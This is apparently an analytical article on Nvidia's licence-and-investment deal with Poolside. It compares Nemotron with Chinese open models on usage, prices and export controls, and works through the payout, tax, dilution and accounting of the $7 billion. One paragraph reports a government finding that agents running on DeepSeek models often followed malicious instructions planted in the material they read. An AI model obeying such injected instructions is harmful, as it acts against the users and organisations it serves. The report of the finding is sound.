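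Nvidia credits the Nemotron Coalition with helping to build Nemotron 4, and 杨 lists several of the partners, but neither mentions Poolside. This is weak evidence about what Poolside's engineers are doing, because anyone who accepted Nvidia's offer now works for Nvidia, and companies rarely credit individual teams in a press release. The engineers almost certainly didn't start before late August, when Nvidia had already settled part of the design, so they have probably influenced post-training more than the architecture.

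### Downloads and users

Chinese models made up about 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, up from low single digits in late 2024, according to Tao. Alibaba has reported more than 3 billion downloads of its open models in six months.

These numbers exaggerate how many people use the models. One company's servers may download the same file thousands of times, and a download of a tiny model counts as much as a download of Kimi K3. A better guide would be each model's share of the tokens processed through routing services such as OpenRouter, which send developers' requests to many models. But that would miss companies that run a model on their own machines, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons for choosing open weights.

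Named customers are more convincing. Tao cites a Bloomberg report that Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen for its latest regional model, and Malaysia's communications ministry hosts a DeepSeek model. The Global Times picks examples that favour China, but these are specific enough to check.

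DoorDash also appears in Nvidia's December announcement, as a user of its Kumo models for data in tables. Customers evidently don't choose one country's models for everything, so Nvidia could win or lose their business one task at a time.

The most capable open models aren't always the most widely used. Alibaba has the most downloads, but Moonshot has the best model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground mainly in repetitive automation, where users may prefer a cheap model that is good enough to a more capable one. Nvidia's small, fast models suit that market, so Nemotron could become widely used without ever beating Moonshot's Kimi.

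### Prices

The best Chinese open model is no longer especially cheap, at least when customers buy it from its developer, so the sceptics are out of date on price.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4.00 | $20.00 | Worked out from Willison |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | $2.00 | $10.00 | Willison |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | Willison |
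| Ergo | $1.00 | $3.00 | TrustList |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | $0.60 | $2.60 | *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* (median of several sellers) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | $0.06 | $0.20 | Artificial Analysis |

Moonshot charges as much for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, and more than three times what Amazon charges for Ergo's output. Other companies can host K3.1 Pro and charge less than Moonshot, but they need a lot of hardware.

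Price per token can be misleading because some models use far more tokens than others to finish the same job. On one of Amazon's internal coding tests, Ergo cost $1.41 per task, only about 10% less than K3.1 Pro at $1.58. Ergo was also faster, taking 14.3 minutes per task compared with 21.7 for K3.1 Pro. Nvidia's promise of faster token generation could therefore be valuable if Nemotron 4 doesn't need many more tokens to reach an answer.

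### Nvidia's advantage in computing power

Nvidia makes the chips that other AI developers are short of. Its commitments to rent computing power had also roughly tripled in the year to August, according to TMTPost (钛媒体). Moonshot, by contrast, ran short of computing power within three days of launching Kimi K3.

Nvidia almost certainly had more computing power than Moonshot in June, but Nemotron 3 Ultra still scored 6 points lower than Kimi K2.6. Nvidia also has to divide its computers among many projects, from robotics to biology, while Moonshot can concentrate on Kimi. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments and train larger models, but they still have to work out which experiments are worth running. If Nvidia lacked practice tasks and people who knew how to use them, as Catanzaro's comments suggest, more GPUs would have been a poor substitute for Poolside's engineers.

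### Export controls and distillation

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers have still built excellent models. It is impossible to know how much better those models would have been with unlimited chips. Xiang overstated the case in telling the Global Times that Chinese developers had turned out not to need Nvidia's chips for training, because DeepSeek was reportedly still using them.

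The US government has been closing ways around the controls. A Chinese developer that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country, a gap known as the remote access loophole. Lambert's podcast notes link to two November articles about a new remote access rule from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, including "The Remote Access Rule Will Slow China’s AI". Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* that the United States has been shutting down GPU smuggling routes and that rental prices for cloud GPUs in Asia have since fallen. Prices may have fallen because Chinese customers had been renting many of those GPUs and had to stop, but new supply could also explain the drop.

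If the rules work, their effects will be delayed. Moonshot has already trained K3.1 Pro, and nobody can take its weights back. A chip shortage would affect models that start training now and come out in 2027, when Nvidia also hopes to release Nemotron 4 Ultra. The restrictions that cost Nvidia chip sales in China could therefore help Nemotron's ranking as much as the work of Poolside's engineers does.

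It is also uncertain how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training their models on answers from American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI published articles about defending their models against it in October and November respectively. The Global Times editorial calls the issue a "false narrative" that American companies use to protect their profits. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, better defences should make them fall further behind during 2027. If their lag stays at about three months, the editorial will look more credible.

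### Buyers who want to avoid Chinese models

Nvidia can win customers who won't use a Chinese model at all, even if its own model doesn't beat Kimi. Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China in the long term, according to Lambert's podcast.

Government tests have added to these worries. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents running on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. This matters to a bank that lets an agent read its email. But the models the centre tested are now more than a year old, and it belongs to a government openly competing with China. Its findings justify testing V4 and K3.1 Pro before using them, but are a poor basis for assuming they share this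 weakness.

An American model isn't automatically safer. Buyers who rule out Chinese models can still choose Ergo or Mistral Large 4, and for these customers Amazon is now Nvidia's main competitor.

### What would count as success

Nemotron 4 Super will probably be too small for a fair comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia's last two Super models had about 120 billion parameters, close to the size of Laguna S 2.1. If the new one is a similar size, it should be the best open model of that size, Chinese or not, on independent tests of long tasks, and should run about as fast as Nvidia has promised. It should at least beat Laguna's 40.4% on DeepSWE, since Nvidia has made offers to the people who built Laguna.

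The trillion-parameter model has a harder target. To meet the aim reported in August, it would have to score at least as well as the best Chinese open model available when Nvidia publishes its weights. In December, the best one scored 337 on the Progress Index. The target will have risen by the time Nvidia's model appears. If Chinese developers stay three months behind the closed frontier, they will have an open model at about 368 by early March 2027. An American model would need to score at least 323, the same as Ergo, to avoid being outclassed when it arrives.

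Nvidia will probably pass Ergo's current score, since it has the computing power, a much larger team than before and several published designs to learn from. The first Nemotron 4 Ultra probably won't overtake the Chinese leader, because Nvidia would have to close the gap by far more than any recent Nemotron release has, while Moonshot keeps improving its own models. Nvidia's odds would improve if the new export rules hurt Chinese training runs.

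Even with a good result, it would be unclear how much Poolside had contributed. The best clue would be if Nemotron 4 Super improved on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL much more in coding than in mathematics or languages, since Poolside's engineers know coding best.

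## Where the $7 billion goes

Most of the money in the Poolside deal is unlikely to come back to Nvidia as chip sales. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion licence fee to its investors, who have no particular need for GPUs. Poolside keeps the other $1 billion and could spend some or all of it on Nvidia's chips. So at most about a seventh of the money clearly fits what critics call circular financing.

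The failed round of October 2025 fitted it much better, because Nvidia would have helped Poolside pay for a cluster of Nvidia's own GPUs.

### The fee and the tax on it

The fee is about 5% of Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter. It is about a fifth of the $28.1 billion that Nvidia returned to shareholders that quarter through dividends and buybacks, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But it equals 85% of Nvidia's research spending in the July quarter.

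Poolside may not be able to pass the full $6 billion on to shareholders. A licence fee is income, and a US company pays 21% federal tax on its profit. On $6 billion that would be about $1.26 billion, more than Nvidia is investing in Poolside's shares. Past losses would reduce the bill, but probably not by much, because Poolside had raised only a little over $600 million by 2025. It isn't clear from the reports whether the $6 billion payout is before or after this tax, or which country would collect it, since Poolside also has an office in Paris. If shareholders do receive the full $6 billion, the tax would have to come from other money, most obviously the new $1 billion.

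### Staff, founders and investors

Reports conflict on who gets the money. Autobound (2026), a service for salespeople, summarises a French report in which the employees joining Nvidia share about $6 billion and the founders receive about $1 billion. TNW and 杨 report that Poolside's letter and Bloomberg's sources describe a payout to shareholders instead.

The French version is almost certainly wrong. Its two sums add up to the whole $7 billion, which would leave nothing for the investors. They also match the licence fee and the share purchase exactly, so somebody has probably assigned the two payments to the wrong people. The same report wrongly gives the $12 billion valuation as the price of the deal.

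Dividing $6 billion by the 109 job offers gives about $55 million per offer. That is a fair measure of what Nvidia is paying per engineer if the software is worth nothing to it, but it isn't what each person will be paid. Staff share in the fee only if they own Poolside shares or options to buy them.

Many of them probably do. Startups often set aside 10% to 20% of their shares for employees, which here would be worth $600 million to $1.2 billion. If the 109 people held 10% of the company in equal parts, each would get about $5.5 million before tax. But the earliest engineers would get far more than recent recruits, and some of the money would go to people who have already left. People who move to Nvidia might also lose any options they haven't yet earned, unless Poolside lets them keep those options.

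Their pay at Nvidia is a separate cost. Nobody has reported what the offers are worth, and Nvidia may be adding large grants of its own shares.

The founders' share also depends on their holdings, which they have not disclosed. Kant, Warner and Garcia would together need to own about 17% of Poolside to receive $1 billion. That is quite possible for three founders, so the French figure could be roughly right by accident.

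### What a shareholder gets

The shares Nvidia gets for its new investment will make up 1/13 of Poolside, or 7.7%, so every existing stake will shrink to 12/13 of its previous percentage. The table assumes that Poolside pays out the full $6 billion in proportion to shares held before the deal, and that nobody else buys new shares.

| Stake before the deal | Share of the payout | Stake after the deal | Value of remaining stake at $13 billion |
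|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6 million | 0.09% | $12 million |
| 1% | $60 million | 0.92% | $120 million |
| 2.5% | $150 million | 2.31% | $300 million |
| 10% | $600 million | 9.23% | $1.2 billion |

At Poolside's 2024 valuation of about $3 billion, a 1% stake cost roughly $30 million. An investor who bought one then would get back twice that in cash and keep shares worth $120 million on paper. Few venture investments do this well within three years, even though Poolside had just given up on its original plan.

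The payout may not be exactly proportional. Venture investors usually have a preference, a right to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything. If investors took back about $600 million first and then shared in the rest, an employee with 1% would get about $54 million rather than $60 million. But preferences often apply only when a company is sold or closed down, and Poolside is being neither sold nor closed down. The Information reported in December 2025, days after Nvidia's deal with Groq, that investors wanted protection in deals of this kind.

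Groq's deal also shows that a fee can take time to reach shareholders. Groq expected $17 billion in cash from Nvidia, and in February The Information reported a $7.6 billion payout to shareholders. Nvidia still owed about $3.9 billion for the licence in late January, so it had probably paid around $13 billion by then. The rest may have gone on tax or to staff, or Groq may have kept it for a later payout. Poolside has given itself until the end of 2027, which would make sense if Nvidia is paying in instalments again.

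### Does Nvidia get some of its own fee back?

A small part of the money would probably go to Nvidia itself. Nvidia has owned part of Poolside since the startup's $500 million funding round in 2024, as Dataconomy notes, and an ordinary payout goes to every shareholder unless one agrees to give up its share.

The size of Nvidia's old stake in Poolside is unknown. If it was 2.5%, Nvidia would get back $150 million of its own fee. Even if Nvidia had supplied the entire round, which it didn't, it would have owned about 17% and got back $1 billion.

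In theory, Nvidia could recover another $460 million or so if its new shares counted towards the payout. But the $12 billion valuation leaves out the licence fee, which suggests that Nvidia priced those shares as if the $6 billion had already gone to the old shareholders.

Any payout Nvidia receives on its Poolside shares makes the licence a little cheaper. Nvidia would report the payout with its investment income, probably without naming Poolside. The critics aren't worried about this money because Nvidia can't count it as chip revenue.

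Nvidia may also record a gain on its old shares, because the August investment values Poolside at about four times its 2024 valuation. A 2.5% stake bought for about $75 million would now be worth $300 million, a paper gain of $225 million. That is about 1% of the investment gains Nvidia reported for the six months to July.

### What the $1 billion will buy

Poolside has not said how it will spend the $1 billion. Its founders have lost their cluster and expect future profits to come from scientific discovery, so they could plausibly spend it on laboratories, new staff or computing. They may also need part of it for tax.

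If Poolside keeps training models, Nvidia will probably get a good part of the money, since Poolside trained its Laguna models on Nvidia's chips. Poolside would most likely rent the chips from a cloud company rather than buy them. Some of the rent would pay for the cloud company's buildings, electricity and profit, and Nvidia would gain a new sale only if the cloud company bought more GPUs as a result. Poolside does have an alternative in Amazon's Trainium chips, which it has used to run its models for customers.

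None of the reports mentions a condition that Poolside use Nvidia hardware. Nvidia did insist on something close to that in return for guaranteeing OpenAI's leases in Ohio, so if there really is no such condition here, that is a point in Nvidia's favour. But Poolside may choose Nvidia's chips even without a contract requiring it, because Nvidia is both its supplier and a large shareholder.

Even if Poolside spent the full $1 billion on Nvidia's chips in a single quarter, the purchases would add less than 1% to Nvidia's revenue that quarter, or about 19 hours of sales at the October-quarter rate.

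The price of the shares is a little suspicious. Nvidia is paying the valuation from the failed 2025 round for a company that may have lost nearly all its engineers. Suppose Poolside is worth $3 billion without the fee, as it was in 2024. The new money would raise that to $4 billion, making Nvidia's 7.7% worth about $310 million. The other $690 million would in effect be a gift to the existing shareholders, and the true price of the licence and the engineers would be closer to $6.7 billion. This is only an illustration, because outsiders can't value a company that has not disclosed its plans.

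### How Nvidia will record the licence

Accounting doesn't change where the cash goes, but it determines when the cost reduces Nvidia's reported profit. There are three main possibilities.

- Nvidia could treat the $6 billion as an immediate expense, which would take the whole sum out of one quarter's profit.
- It could record the licence as an asset and write it down over its useful life. Over five years, that would cost $300 million a quarter.
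- It could treat the deal as the purchase of a business. It would then put a value on the software and write that down, and record the rest of the price as goodwill, the part that a buyer can't assign to any particular asset. Goodwill stays on the books at full value until the company decides it has lost some.

Nvidia probably did not expense the $6 billion fee immediately. On 26 August, six days after news of the deal, it forecast operating expenses of about $9.2 billion for the October quarter, which left no room for a charge of that size. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) gives operating income of $77.5 billion for that quarter. With a gross margin of 74.8%, this implies operating expenses of about $9.1 billion, close to the forecast. The fee can't have gone into the cost of sales either, because it would have cut the gross margin by five percentage points,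 and the margin was above forecast.

Nvidia expects operating expenses of about $11.0 billion for the January quarter, according to secwatch.observer. That is an increase of $1.9 billion, of which the quarter's extra week accounts for roughly $700 million. The remaining $1.2 billion or so is far too small to include the whole licence fee, so Nvidia has either recorded the licence as an asset or not recorded it yet.

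The Groq deal is the best guide to which kind of asset Nvidia will record. In its August filing, Nvidia describes the money it still owes for Groq's non-exclusive licence as "accrued purchase consideration", a term used for buying a business. The figures are also consistent with an acquisition. In January, a month after the Groq deal, Nvidia valued all its patents and licensed technology at only $230 million. Its assets from acquisitions, such as software and designs, came to $3.1 billion after write-downs. Even if all of that came from Groq, more than four fifths of the $17 billion must be somewhere else, most likely in Nvidia's $20.8 billion of goodwill.

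US accounting rules allow this because they are based on what the buyer gets. A trained team and its tools can count as a business, even if the contract is only a licence. Merger law uses a different test, so Nvidia's accounts don't prove that either deal was a merger, though a government lawyer would probably quote them to argue that it was.

If Nvidia treats Poolside the same way and the split is similar, about $4.9 billion of the fee would become goodwill. Writing down the other $1.1 billion over five years would cost around $55 million a quarter, less than a thousandth of Nvidia's operating income. The largest payment in the deal would barely affect Nvidia's reported profit unless the company later decided the goodwill had lost value. The treatment could differ if few of the 109 engineers accept, because Nvidia would have the software without much of a team.

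Nvidia's October-quarter report should make this clearer. If Nvidia records the $6 billion as a licence, its line for patents and licensed technology would become more than ten times as large. If it uses the Groq method instead, the split between software and goodwill would give the first real indication of how much Nvidia thinks the Model Factory is worth without the people. Nvidia might also have to count as pay any money that depends on engineers staying, which would help show how much of the fee goes to staff.

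### What could return as chip sales

| Money | Where it goes | Could it return as chip sales? |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion fee | Poolside's shareholders, possibly after tax | Very little, and only indirectly |
| Nvidia's share of that payout | Nvidia | No, it returns as investment income |
| $1 billion for new shares | Poolside | Yes, up to the full amount |

Some of the $6 billion could still reach Nvidia indirectly. Venture funds normally pass their returns to their backers, such as pension funds and universities, and some of those will invest in AI again. If a tenth of the fee went into new AI startups and those startups spent half of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would sell $300 million more. But investors do this with profits from any successful company, and Nvidia has no control over it.

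The deal would also be an expensive way to create sales. Even if all $7 billion came back as chip orders, Nvidia would make about $5.2 billion of gross profit on them at its current margin, leaving it $1.8 billion short. Only the software, the engineers and a small stake in Poolside would be left to make up the difference, so Nvidia must want at least some of those for their own sake.

A more plausible loop involves spending outside the $7 billion. Nvidia rents cloud computing for projects that include Nemotron, according to its August filing, and any Poolside engineers who join Nemotron will need computing. If Nvidia rents more of it for them, cloud companies may buy more Nvidia GPUs.

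Outsiders would need to see Poolside's computing contracts for 2027, including the supplier, type of chip and amount, to settle what happens to the $1 billion. The share purchase agreement would show whether Nvidia attached any conditions. Poolside is private and doesn't have to publish either document. The first clue will probably come when a cloud company announces Poolside as a customer, as CoreWeave did in October 2025.
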